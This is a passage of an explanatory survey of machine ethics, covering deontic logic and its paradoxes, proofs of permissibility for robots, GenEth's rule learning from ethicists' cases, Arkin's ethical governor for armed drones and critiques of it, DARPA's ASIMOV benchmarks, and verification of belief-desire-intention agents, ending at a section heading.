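# Machine ethics in formal logic: writing norms down and proving that AI systems keep to them

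## Stating ethical rules in deontic logic

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines such as hospital robots, driverless cars and software programs consider ethics when they choose actions. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, described the goal as ethically acceptable behavior toward human users, and perhaps toward other machines, and argued that this calls for machines that represent ethical principles explicitly. One branch of the field does this by writing ethical rules as formulas and making a machine consult them before it acts. Researchers then try to prove that the machine keeps to them.

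An ethical rule is a norm, meaning that it makes something obligatory, permitted or forbidden, possibly under a condition. A nurse can follow the norm "Do not withhold pain medication from a patient who needs it", but nobody can prove anything from it as it stands. Each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines by a rule that depends only on their form, and English sentences have no fixed form in this sense. This norm also leaves open whether a ten-minute delay counts as withholding, who owes the patient the medication, and what should happen once somebody has withheld it. Whoever translates the norm into logic has to settle such questions.

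### Obligation, permission and prohibition as operators

A logic for stating ethical rules must allow for violations, a point Shea-Blymyer (2021) illustrates with a stop sign in *Deontic Logic for Normative Autonomous Systems*. If "the car stops at the stop sign" is written as a necessary truth in the ordinary logic of necessity, it holds in every possible world. Then no car can ever run the sign, but a real car will if its brakes fail. Deontic logic, which the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright established as a symbolic logic in 1951, allows for such violations. Its main operator is O, and Op reads "it is obligatory that p". On the usual interpretation, Op is true when p holds in every ideal world, meaning every world in which all obligations are met. The actual world need not be ideal, so Op can be true even when p is false.

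*Designing Normative Theories of Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) defines prohibition and permission in terms of obligation, so neither needs a separate basic operator. With ¬ for "not", "it is forbidden that p" is Fp = O¬p, meaning it ought to be that not p. "It is permitted that p" is Pp = ¬O¬p, meaning there is no obligation that not p.

Standard deontic logic (SDL), the simplest widely used system, has three axiom schemas and two rules of inference. The arrow reads "if ... then".

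- **Axiom 1:** every tautology, that is, every formula that is true because of its "and", "or", "not" and "if" alone, such as "p or not p".
- **Axiom 2:** O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If it ought to be that p brings q with it, and p ought to be, then q ought to be.
- **Axiom 3:** Op → ¬O¬p. Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Put differently, whatever is obligatory is permitted.
- **Modus ponens:** from p and p → q, infer q.
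- **Necessitation:** if p is a theorem, infer Op.

Necessitation applies only to what the logic alone proves, so it cannot be used to derive "the patient ought to be in pain" from "the patient is in pain".

A short derivation shows how SDL works and reveals its first oddity. Let m be "you mail the letter" and b be "you burn it", and suppose Om. The formula m → (m or b) is a tautology, so necessitation gives O(m → (m or b)). Axiom 2 and modus ponens then give O(m or b). In SDL, then, a duty to mail the letter implies a duty to mail it or burn it, which you can fulfil by burning it. Logicians call this Ross's paradox. It is awkward but does limited damage, since the duty to mail the letter still stands.

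### Acting only on a proof of permissibility

*Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots* (Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello, 2006) proposes using deontic logic to govern a robot's actions. The robot performs an action only if the action is provably permissible in a deontic logic that humans have selected. It must also perform every relevant obligatory action, subject to ties and conflicts among its available actions.

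The method starts with an ethical code that humans choose and write in English. Bringsjord and colleagues take no side between ethical theories, and a hospital could mix them, with utilitarian rules for the dosage of painkillers and strict duties about mercy killing. Because machines of the time could not work from English directly, logicians rewrite the code as formulas. They add a background ontology, which supplies the non-ethical vocabulary (patients, medications, surgical procedures, moments of time) and general truths such as "if a is later than b and b is later than c, then a is later than c". They also add formulas for the facts of the particular domain, such as the hospital's floor plan. An automated prover searches this theory for proofs, while a model finder looks for situations that show a formula does not follow. If neither gives an answer, the robot suspends its behavior and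 human overseers take over, using an interactive reasoning system to query the provers and reason about the results. Few people can read the output of many automated provers, so Bringsjord and colleagues want the overseers to get proofs in natural deduction, a style close to the way mathematicians argue.

They give three reasons for using logic. Ethicists already state theories and dilemmas as sentences and reason from them. Logic has a long record of success in computer science. And proof justifies a kind of trust that testing cannot, because a robot may pass every test and still misbehave later, whereas the conclusion of a valid proof must be true if its premises are. The last reason is the most important, but it depends on the premises being true. If the record of the domain lists the wrong patient as the one on life support, a valid proof can conclude that a lethal action is permissible.

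### Two robots and four codes

The worked example in the 2006 paper is an intensive care unit at night. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support who is expected to recover. Robot R2 looks after a patient in severe pain who needs a very costly drug. R1 could terminate the life support to obtain organs for five people on waiting lists. R2 could delay the drug to save the hospital money. Four candidate codes give these instructions:

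| Code | R1 (life support) | R2 (pain medication) | Best outcome provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | ought to terminate | no rule | no |
| Extended harsh | ought to terminate | ought to delay | no |
| Benevolent | no rule | ought not to delay | no |
| Extended benevolent | ought not to terminate | ought not to delay | yes |

Bringsjord and colleagues also rank the four possible outcomes. In the best, life support continues and the drug arrives on time. The outcome is bad if only the drug is late, worse if only the life support ends, and worst if both happen. They then assume each code in turn and use the prover to check whether the best outcome follows.

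The best outcome follows only from the extended benevolent code. The two harsh codes fail because of their harmful rules. The plain benevolent code has no objectionable rules, but it requires only that R2 deliver the drug. The best outcome also requires R1 to leave the life support running, and no formula in the code settles what R1 does, so the proof fails.

The step from "R1 ought to keep the life support running" to "R1 keeps it running" depends on the assumption that the robots fulfil their obligations. Strictly, this assumption covers only "stringent" obligations, where a robot is obliged to see to it that it is obliged, and it is left to human oversight and the interactive system to establish that the obligations in question are of this kind. Because obedience is assumed, the proof can help overseers select a code by showing which one would lead to the outcome they want if the robots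 obeyed it, but it gives no evidence that any actual robot obeys. Getting that evidence requires examining the robot's own program, for example by model checking, an automatic search through every possible run of a model of the system.

### When someone has already broken an obligation

The first threat Bringsjord and colleagues see to their method is that human colleagues will sometimes fail in their duties. Ordinary morality has many rules for such failures. Someone who has hurt a friend should apologize, and someone who returns library books late must pay a fine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* collects examples of these contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply because another obligation has been broken. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that SDL cannot handle them, and the 2006 paper retells the problem with a surgeon named Jones. Let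 s be "Jones performs the lifesaving surgery" and t be "Jones tells the patient that he will".

1. Os. Jones ought to operate.
2. O(s → t). It ought to be that if Jones operates, he tells the patient.
3. ¬s → O¬t. If Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.
4. ¬s. Jones does not operate.
5. Os → Ot, from line 2 by axiom 2.
6. Ot, from lines 1 and 5.
7. O¬t, from lines 3 and 4.
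8. ¬O¬t, from line 6 by axiom 3. This contradicts line 7.

The situation in lines 1 to 4 is ordinary and has probably occurred in some hospital. The contradiction is dangerous for a robot that acts on proofs of permissibility, because in classical logic every formula follows from a contradiction. Once Jones does wrong by skipping the surgery, the robot can prove from its theory that any action is permissible, including terminating a patient's life support.

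Patching SDL does not help much. If one drops axiom 3, lines 6 and 7 no longer contradict each other, but with the remaining axioms they still imply that everything is obligatory. One can also rewrite line 2 as s → Ot, but that formula follows from line 4, and the English sentence it represents surely does not follow from the fact that Jones stays away from the operating room.

A more promising repair treats conditional obligation as a separate notion. O(q/p) means "q is obligatory given p". On an early account, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, it is true when q holds in all the best of the worlds where p holds. In the surgery case, we can rank worlds where Jones operates and tells the patient as best, worlds where he does neither as next best, and all others as worse. Jones operates in the best worlds overall, so he ought to operate.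 He tells the patient in the best worlds with surgery, so O(t/s) is true. He doesn't tell the patient in the best worlds without surgery, so O(¬t/¬s) is true. All four statements can therefore hold together when Jones fails to operate.

This account gives up factual detachment, the inference from p and O(q/p) to Oq. Even if Jones does not operate, "given no surgery, do not tell" does not yield an unconditional duty not to tell. The account keeps deontic detachment, the inference from Op and O(q/p) to Oq, so Jones still has an unconditional duty to tell the patient about an operation that will not take place. One can fairly ask what use a conditional duty is if no duty follows when its condition comes true. Defenders often answer with a restricted rule that allows the inference to Oq once p is settled and nobody can change it any more.

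Other logicians keep factual detachment and give up deontic detachment. They have trouble with the case of a murderer who ought to kill gently if he kills at all. Under factual detachment, the fact that he will kill makes a gentle killing obligatory, even while he could still refrain. Tracking times and actions carefully does not solve the puzzle, because it also arises in cases that involve neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites one: there ought to be no dogs; if there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs; if there are dogs, there ought to be warning signs; there are dogs. A designer who wants a robot to respond sensibly when a rule is broken has to choose which inference to give up, and every choice so far gives bad results in some cases.

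### Choosing among the logics

SDL is also poorly suited to robotics because it doesn't represent agents. The sentence "It ought to be that the patient receives the drug" doesn't specify which robot should deliver it. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore used a logic by the philosopher John Horty for the hospital example. Its basic statements have the form "an agent sees to it that something holds."

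Horty models time as a branching tree. A history is one complete path through the tree, and an action is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent has taken it. The agent sees to it that A if its action guarantees A, meaning that A holds in every history the action leaves open. Each history has a numerical value. One action dominates another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and an action is optimal if no other action strictly dominates it. An agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A.

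Shea-Blymyer applies this to a rule for holiday cottages: there must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. The history without a fence has the value 9, the one with a white fence 8, and the one with a fence of another color 7. The only optimal action is to have no fence, so the owner ought to have none. Among the actions compatible with a fence, putting up a white one is best, which yields the conditional duty without contradiction. But if a fence is unavoidable, every action guarantees one, so the logic yields an obligation to have a fence, which conflicts with the rule against fences. The logic therefore cannot express duties that someone can no longer meet, although people often reason about them.

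Benzmüller and colleagues built LogiKEy to compare these many imperfect logics on the same case. It is a framework and method for testing deontic logics, and ethical or legal theories written in them, inside higher-order logic, a very expressive classical logic for which good provers already exist. LogiKEy translates a deontic formula into a statement about possible worlds, which an existing prover can work with directly. For example, O(q/p) becomes "for every world w, if p holds at w and w is at least as good as every world where p holds, then q holds at w." Translating all of system E, Lennart Åqvist's logic of conditional obligation, takes about 30 lines of code.

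Their test case comes from European data protection law. A company must process personal data lawfully and erase any data it has processed unlawfully. By a separate agreement, it must keep data it has processed lawfully. It has processed Peter's data unlawfully. With these norms written in SDL, the provers derived a duty to erase Peter's data, a duty to keep them, and a duty to kill Mary, whom none of the norms mention. With the same norms written in system E, the model finder produced a consistent model and a counterexample to the duty to kill Mary.

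Consistency is a real gain, but it does not ensure that a machine will act correctly. Under system E's definitions, the company still has an unconditional duty to keep Peter's data, because in the best worlds it processed them lawfully. The duty to erase them remains conditional, so a machine that acted only on unconditional duties would wrongly keep them. In a shorter companion paper, *A Deontic Logic Reasoning Infrastructure*, Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre ran the example in input/output logic, which stores norms as "if a then b" rules and derives what they require given the facts. There the provers derived the duty to erase within milliseconds. They expect the search for a single best deontic logic to stay open for a long time, and these results make that plausible.

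### Two proposals from 2026

Every code so far applies to actions and requires rules listed in advance. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, tries to avoid both by formalizing Immanuel Kant's test of universal law. The logic evaluates maxims, which pair an action with its purpose. A maxim is permissible if and only if no contradiction follows when the agent wills both the maxim and a world where everyone with that purpose acts the same way.

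In Olson's main example, Karli considers making Jan a false promise of repayment to get money for travel. The background knowledge contains three facts: somebody else also wants travel money, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. If everyone who wants travel money promises falsely, then at least one person does, so nobody believes such promises and they no longer bring in money. Karli thus wills a world where her false promise does not get her the money, but in acting on her maxim she takes the promise to be a cause of getting it. This contradiction makes the maxim impermissible. A surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save the patient's life passes the test, since cutting would still save lives if every surgeon did it, so surgery does not have to be entered as an exception to a rule against harm.

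Olson's method needs no list of moral rules, but its inputs require a good deal of judgment. Olson assumes that the maxims are supplied, and concedes that a murder described as "destroying a collection of cells" might pass. The fact about trust is also far too strong as written, since it implies that one liar anywhere would end all belief in promises; Olson plans to add quantifiers such as "few" and "most". Olson also adds a cautious default, which treats any maxim that the logic cannot prove permissible as impermissible. This does not protect against missing facts, because a maxim is permissible if it leads to no contradiction, and a system with fewer facts finds fewer contradictions. For example, the false promise becomes permissible if the fact about trust is missing.

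*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (Engesser and Ciabattoni, 2026) deals with decisions where full compliance may be impossible and the facts uncertain. ("Doxastic" means concerning belief.) Each norm has a weight, and the agent picks the decision with the smallest total weight of violations, assuming the worst about whatever it does not know. Suppose a driverless car ought to move right for an emergency vehicle, with weight 1, and must not move right if a cyclist is there, with weight 2. The car believes that an emergency vehicle is coming and has no belief about whether a cyclist is there. Moving right could violate the norm of weight 2, while staying put violates only the norm of weight 1, so the car stays. If there was in fact no cyclist, moving right would have been better because it would have violated neither norm. Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the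 best decision given the agent's beliefs is the same as the best decision given the facts when the norms depend only on what the agent believes ("do not move right if you cannot rule out a cyclist") and those beliefs are true.

This logic keeps factual detachment, and an action can be both obligatory and forbidden without contradiction. Each violation carries a numerical penalty, so breaking a duty and then also the duty that repairs it is worse than breaking the first alone. The gentle murderer paradox is less troubling, because not killing carries a lower penalty than killing gently, as long as not killing is still an option. But the guarantee differs from that of the 2006 method, under which a robot acts only with a proof that the action is permissible. Here the robot does whatever is least bad, according to the penalties a designer assigns.

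### Speed, and domains without a code

Bringsjord and colleagues raised two further concerns about their own method. Reasoning tends to be slower in more expressive logics, and even Asimov's First Law of Robotics, that a robot may not harm a human being, requires a formula about all possible states of affairs, which nothing in the hospital example needed. They were fairly relaxed about this because they estimated that the theory for one domain would contain at most about four million formulas, and they believed provers could already search sets of that size fast enough.

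Later work partly supports them. Higher-order logic is undecidable, so no program can answer every query in it, but Benzmüller and colleagues found that this often did not hinder their experiments. Their model finders did fail on one relative of Horty's logic, because it needs infinite models and the finders search only finite ones. Engesser and Ciabattoni made reasoning faster by restricting the language so that obligations apply only to simple statements, never to "p or q", which also blocks Ross's paradox. For norms that depend only on the agent's own beliefs, the problem of finding the best decision can then be translated efficiently into a standard optimization problem with mature solvers, although they have not yet implemented the translation.

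Faster provers do not solve the remaining problem, which is that humans may be unable to formulate an ethical code for some domain. There would then be nothing to formalize, and Bringsjord and colleagues say their approach is powerless in that case. They strongly recommend against deploying robots in life-or-death situations if ethicists and computer scientists cannot state the governing principles in clear English or another natural language.

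## Deriving rules from expert judgments and blocking forbidden actions

Ethicists who cannot state a code for some domain may still agree about particular cases in it. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presented a program that uses this agreement. An ethicist describes cases and judges which of two actions is better in each, and the program derives a general rule that fits all the judgments.

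One way to make a machine obey such rules is to add an ethical governor, a component that checks each proposed action against explicit rules and blocks or replaces any that break them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed the best-known one, for armed robots.

### Learning a rule from cases

In GenEth's main example, an automated system has to decide whether to take control of a car whose driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. Five duties bear on the decision: to prevent collisions, stay in the lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Each action gets a score for each duty, positive if it satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. Anderson and Anderson hold that nothing else about an action matters ethically, so they represent it as a tuple, or ordered list, of these scores.

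Each case compares two actions. Subtracting the worse action's scores from the better one's gives a positive example, which the rule must cover, and reversing the subtraction gives a negative example, which it must not cover. The rule is a set of clauses, each setting minimum values for some of the differences. One action counts as preferable to another if its scores minus the other's meet every minimum in at least one clause. GenEth finds these minimums using inductive logic programming, a machine-learning technique that searches for a logical rule covering all the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

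In the first case, there is an object ahead and the driver moves into a clear lane. Only collision, lane and autonomy matter so far, and scores are listed in that order. Taking control scores (1, −1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). The ethicist prefers to leave the driver alone, so subtracting the first set of scores from the second gives the positive case, (0, 0, 2), and the reverse gives the negative case, (0, 0, −2). Since scores run from −1 to 1, differences run from −2 to 2. The program starts with the minimums (−2, −2, −2), which cover every possible case, and raises them until they no longer cover the negative case. Raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 is enough.

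In the second case, the driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead. Taking control scores (1, 1, −1) and leaving the driver alone scores (1, −1, 1). This time the ethicist prefers taking control, so the positive case is (0, 2, −2) and the negative case is (0, −2, 2). The first rule gets both wrong, so the program starts again from the lowest minimums and raises them until neither negative case is covered. This yields the clause "lane at least −1 and autonomy at least −1". It covers the first positive case but misses the second, so the program adds another clause, "lane at least 1". Together, the clauses cover both positive cases and neither negative one.

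Later cases add duties and stretch the scales. In the fourth, a driver brakes for a bale of hay with another vehicle close behind, and the ethicist needs scores of 2 and −2 to express how much worse the danger is. If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to find a duty or a difference of degree that separates them. After six cases, GenEth arrives at a rule with five clauses. An action is preferable if the differences in its favor satisfy any one of them:

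- lane at least 1
- collision at least 1
- harm at least 1
- speed at least 1 and harm at least −1
- lane, autonomy, speed and harm all at least −1

"Collision" and "harm" here stand for the duties to prevent them, so higher values are better. Anderson and Anderson paraphrase the rule roughly as follows: staying in the lane is important, collisions and harm to people should be avoided, and speeding should be prevented unless the driver may be trying to save a life.

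The format has advantages over a statistical model. A machine can justify an action by citing the clause that supports it and the cases it was derived from. The method also works with very few examples, which is all that ethicists are likely to supply. The Andersons had also proved in earlier work that a fixed weight for each duty cannot capture how duties interact.

### Testing the rule

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson devised an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares the program's choices with those of ethicists. They gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four domains: reminding patients to take medication, deciding whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists' answers matched the program's in 123 of 140 cases, or 88%.

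That figure overstates the program's performance. About 60% of the questions were cases the program had learned its rules from, and one of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement is 95 of 112, or 85%. The 17 dissenting answers fell on 11 questions, with at most two on each, so six questions must have drawn two dissents. The four outside ethicists were evenly split on those six. Anderson and Anderson take the majority for the program on every question as evidence of consensus, but on those six the majority depended on the ethicist who worked on the project.

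Even perfect agreement would leave most possible situations untested, since the learning procedure guarantees only that the rule fits its training cases. The rule can fail in other cases, as an example that is not in the paper shows. Suppose that taking control would keep the car in its lane but hit a person, while leaving the driver alone would take the car out of its lane and miss the person. Taking control might score (−2, 1, −1, 0, −2), in the order collision, lane, autonomy, speed and harm, and leaving the driver alone (2, −1, 1, 0, 2). The differences in favor of taking control are (−4, 2, −2, 0, −4), which satisfy the first clause because the lane difference is at least 1. The differences in favor of leaving the driver alone are (4, −2, 2, 0, 4), which satisfy the collision and harm clauses. Each action is therefore preferable to the other under the rule. Anderson and Anderson treat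 such actions as equally good, so a car that followed the rule could take control and hit the person.

An ethicist could fix this by adding the case, which would force the program to tighten the lane clause, but someone has to think of the case first.

The rule can also rank actions inconsistently. Anderson and Anderson want to use such rules to sort a machine's options from best to worst. This requires that if one action is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third. Three actions that differ only in autonomy, with scores of −1, 0 and 1, violate this requirement. The rule's last clause allows a loss of one point but not of two, so the first action counts as at least as good as the second, and the second as the third, but the first does not count as at least as good as the third.

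### Whether ethicists' intuitions are a good foundation

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim (2018) object to relying on ethicists' intuitions for the verdicts, however many cases are used. Intuitions are not arguments, and experiments have found that morally irrelevant features of a situation can sway them. Hooker and Kim doubt that professional ethicists' intuitions are more reliable, although they concede that the review they cite measured only whether ethicists live up to their beliefs. They also point out that the method gives no answer when ethicists disagree. The Andersons reply that machines should not make decisions in such cases, but a machine may still face one, and doing nothing would also be a decision.

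Another objection concerns the scores. Suppose a company could raise its share price by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. Hooker and Kim argue that if 10,000 stockholders each gain one point of benefit, the violation of the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh them, whereas −2 would be enough if there were only one stockholder. It makes no sense for the manager's autonomy to depend on how many people would profit from violating it. This objection would be decisive against a system that adds up scores, but GenEth sets minimums. If every clause demanded a minimum for autonomy, no amount of benefit could justify violating it. However, nothing makes the program learn such clauses, and in the driving rule only one of the five clauses sets a minimum for autonomy.

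Hooker and Kim would instead derive rules from a Kantian test, much as Olson does. The test requires the reasons for an action to be consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. It also needs judgment, because somebody has to decide which description of the reasons is true. An ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to a meeting with the boss passes if the stated reason is that narrow, because the situation is rare and the city would not crack down. Hooker and Kim therefore require the most general description that is true of the driver's reasoning, such as "it is really important to be on time", and the driver fails under that description.

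The Andersons' case for relying on experts is more modest than the objection suggests. They claim that ethicists agree about many particular cases, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat humans than on how humans should treat each other. Where ethicists disagree, GenEth can at least locate the disagreement, because it must concern which duties are relevant, how far an action satisfies them or how much they matter. The test results give some support to the claim about machines. The ethicists disagreed most over whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, which the Andersons consider a less likely job for a machine. However, the Andersons had built an earlier system, MedEthEx, on this same dilemma.

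### A governor for armed robots

GenEth's rules are meant to guide a machine's choice among its options, whereas Arkin's governor leaves that choice to other software and vetoes forbidden actions. Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype in 2009, naming it after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe the governor as a largely "bolt-on" component between the software that controls the robot's behavior and the motors and weapons that carry it out. Other researchers have since built governors into agents whose programs they can verify, and placed similar supervisors over agents trained by reinforcement learning.

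The governor's rules come from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that specify when troops on a given mission may use force. It stores each rule as a constraint with seven fields. One of the constraints in the prototype protects cultural sites:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | prohibition (the alternative is obligation) |
| Origin | laws of war |
| Active | yes |
| Brief description | cultural proximity prohibition |
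| Full description | the text of the law, which protects buildings devoted to religion, art, science and so on |
| Classification | a category used to order the constraints |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" means that the robot has identified the target as legitimate. Constraints from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and the design requires two people to authorize any change to them. Rules of engagement go into short-term memory for a single mission.

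When the control software proposes an attack, the governor first turns sensor data, maps and mission information into statements such as "the target is inside the designated kill zone". It then checks the prohibitions. If the logical form of any active prohibition is true, it suppresses the attack. If none is true, it checks the obligations, at least one of which must be true. An attack must therefore be required as well as not forbidden, which is stricter than permission in deontic logic.

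Arkin's design drew on deontic logic, but the prototype used propositional logic, which only combines whole statements with words like "and", "or" and "not". "Forbidden" and "obligatory" are labels on the constraints, and the program cannot derive one obligation from another, so it avoids the paradoxes of standard deontic logic. If an obligation conflicts with a prohibition, the prohibition takes precedence because the governor checks it first. Arkin and colleagues argue that the laws of war and rules of engagement are explicit enough for such simple logic, and expect that fields such as healthcare would need deontic logic.

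An attack that passes both checks must still be proportionate. The governor starts with the most effective weapon available, discards the release positions that would violate a prohibition, and estimates the casualties and structural damage for the rest. A table sets how much collateral damage is allowed for the target's military necessity, which is rated from 1 to 5: none at level 1, low at level 2, medium at levels 3 and 4, and high at level 5. If the least harmful position still exceeds the limit, the governor tries the next most effective weapon. It suppresses the attack if no weapon has an acceptable position.

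### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone. They set the drone's control software to attack any identified enemy target, so that the governor would have attacks to block. In one scenario, the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral inside a kill zone, and the control software orders an attack. The governor records that the target is identified, inside the kill zone and near a cultural landmark, the cemetery. The prohibition on attacks near cultural sites therefore applies, so the governor suppresses the attack and reports which constraint was responsible.

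In the other scenario, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out attacking the convoy, and the rules of engagement contain the obligation "Enemy convoys must be engaged". The governor begins its search with a 500-pound guided bomb. It rejects positions where the blast would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It then chooses one that spares both but might kill the people in the taxi, because that much collateral damage is acceptable at the mission's level of necessity.

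The search stops at the first weapon that meets the limit. The drone also carried Hellfire missiles, whose damage radius for noncombatants was 20 feet in the simulation, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. The missiles had a 20% chance of destroying the convoy, compared with 90% for the bomb. The governor chose the position for the bomb that minimized casualties, but it never compared the bomb with a missile that might have spared the taxi.

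The weapon figures and the entries in the table of tolerable damage were hypothetical, and the simulations gave the program correct information about what was on the ground. The simulations show that the program applies its constraints as intended when its inputs are right. If the drone's map omits the cemetery and its sensors miss it, nothing triggers the prohibition, and the program can approve a forbidden attack.

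### Objections and Arkin's replies

This dependence on perception is central to Noel Sharkey's criticism in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012). Sharkey, a roboticist who advocates a ban on autonomous weapons, describes the governor as a back-end system that relies entirely on recognition systems that others have yet to develop. Arkin and colleagues accept that machines cannot yet identify targets reliably in most situations, but expect them to surpass humans eventually, with better sensors and faster processing. Sharkey also argues that programmers have no usable definition of a civilian, a problem that better sensors would not solve. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant.

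Similar gaps affect the rules of engagement. Amanda Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, recounts the philosopher Andreas Matthias's example of a rule from Kosovo that let soldiers open fire on a person about to commit an act that endangers life, if there was no other way to prevent it. Applying this rule requires judging what a stranger intends. A programmer could write it as a short formula, but the governor would still need another system for the hard part, which is determining when "about to endanger life" is true.

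On proportionality, Noel Sharkey grants that software can handle what he calls the easy problem, choosing and aiming a weapon to limit the damage. The US military already had a program for this. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, given the likely deaths and the expected military advantage. Sharkey thinks only an accountable human commander can make that judgment. Arkin's table gives an answer only because people have already decided how important the target is and how many deaths each level of importance can justify.

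In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, Matthias (2011) considers the name "governor" misleading, because the operator of a steam engine wants its governor to work, whereas an army may want to attack when its governor forbids it. According to Amanda Sharkey's summary, Matthias notes that the military can adjust or override the device when it considers the necessity high enough, and he would rather call it an ethical advisor. He also objects that the governor cannot refuse an immoral order as a soldier can, and that it lets engineers settle questions of military ethics away from public scrutiny.

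The worry about overrides also applies to the governor's companion, which Arkin and colleagues call the ethical adaptor. It keeps a number called "guilt" that rises when an attack does more damage than predicted or when people criticize the robot's conduct. Each time the number passes a threshold, the adaptor disables more of the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. But operators can override it if they accept responsibility. The formula also multiplies guilt by a factor that is lower for more important missions, so the same civilian deaths restrain the robot less on those missions. Noel Sharkey likens the mechanism to a thermostat and suggests the more neutral term "weapons disabler", because talk of guilt may lead lawmakers to believe that robots have moral feelings. Arkin and colleagues do state in a footnote that the robot feels nothing.

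Arkin's general reply is that critics hold the governor to the wrong standard. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he describes the work as "baby-steps" and does not claim to have a system fit for the field. He argues that a robot only needs to obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, not be perfectly ethical, and at first only in narrow situations. He also holds that a human must always bear responsibility for its use. Arkin supports a moratorium on deployment until the technology meets international standards, but considers a ban premature.

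The comparison with soldiers is a serious argument. Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines thought that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. Robots would not act out of anger or a desire for revenge, and they could hold fire even when doing so risked their own destruction. But Arkin has data only about the humans, and two simulated missions with invented numbers cannot show whether robots would do better.

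### Measuring ethical performance

The US military's research agency, DARPA, aims to produce benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to act in it. Its program for this is *ASIMOV*, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. DARPA (2024) announced contracts with seven organizations, including Lockheed Martin and the University of New South Wales. They are building software that generates many variants of a scenario at increasing levels of ethical difficulty. The program does not develop weapons or the algorithms that control them. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, reports that the program is planned to last 24 months and compares the intended framework to Technology Readiness Levels, a widely used scale for the maturity of a technology.

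The program's manager, T. J. Klausutis, admitted at the outset that nobody knew whether its goal was possible. One difficulty is choosing the standard. DARPA defines military operational values as the principles that guide military personnel in their operations, and makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of the program. A system could follow the commander's intent even when the laws of war forbid it, so a benchmark has to measure adherence to each separately. DARPA-funded research has since produced *REBAR* (2026), a "reference ethical benchmark for autonomy readiness".

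Other researchers have begun to test language models that advise commanders. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) benchmarks the models' military decisions for legal risk and moral harm. It argues that such tests are needed before deployment and can reveal biases. It also argues that they cannot settle what counts as lawful military action or who is responsible for it, and cannot fully predict how a model will behave in real conditions.

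*Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025) also assumes reliable perception. It proposes a way to derive the weights of different ethical considerations automatically, and applies the method to an autonomous weapon under rules of engagement in two simulated scenarios. The weapon has a trusted system that recognizes and tracks targets and supplies reliable scores for proportionality.

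## Proving that an agent keeps to its rules

Arkin's team tested their governor in only two simulated missions. The computer scientists Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, with various colleagues, developed a way to prove that a decision-making program picks the least bad of its available options in every situation it can distinguish. The program's designers supply the ranking that determines which option is least bad.

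### Checking the part that decides

The method relies on a common design for robots and unmanned aircraft. Continuous controls keep the vehicle stable and on course, while a separate program makes the high-level decisions, such as which route to take. Certification authorities already know how to assess the controls, because ordinary vehicles have them too. Dennis and Fisher therefore concentrate on the decisions.

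A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent stores beliefs (information about the world, which may be wrong), desires (long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). A programmer also gives it plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. In one aircraft example, the trigger is the goal of completing the mission, the condition is that the agent believes all is well and has a route, and the step is to pass the route to the controls. If the agent comes to believe that the brakes have failed, the condition is false and the agent can no longer use the plan.

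When an agent decides by testing explicit statements, a model checker can check a property against every possible combination of inputs. *Verifiable Machine Ethics* (Dennis, 2023) gives the example of an agent with two rules: stop if it believes there is an obstacle, and follow a path if it believes there is one. The agent may hold or lack each belief, so the checker goes through four cases to establish that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The property covers only beliefs and attempts because the model doesn't include the actual obstacle or brakes.

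### Ranking plans by what they violate

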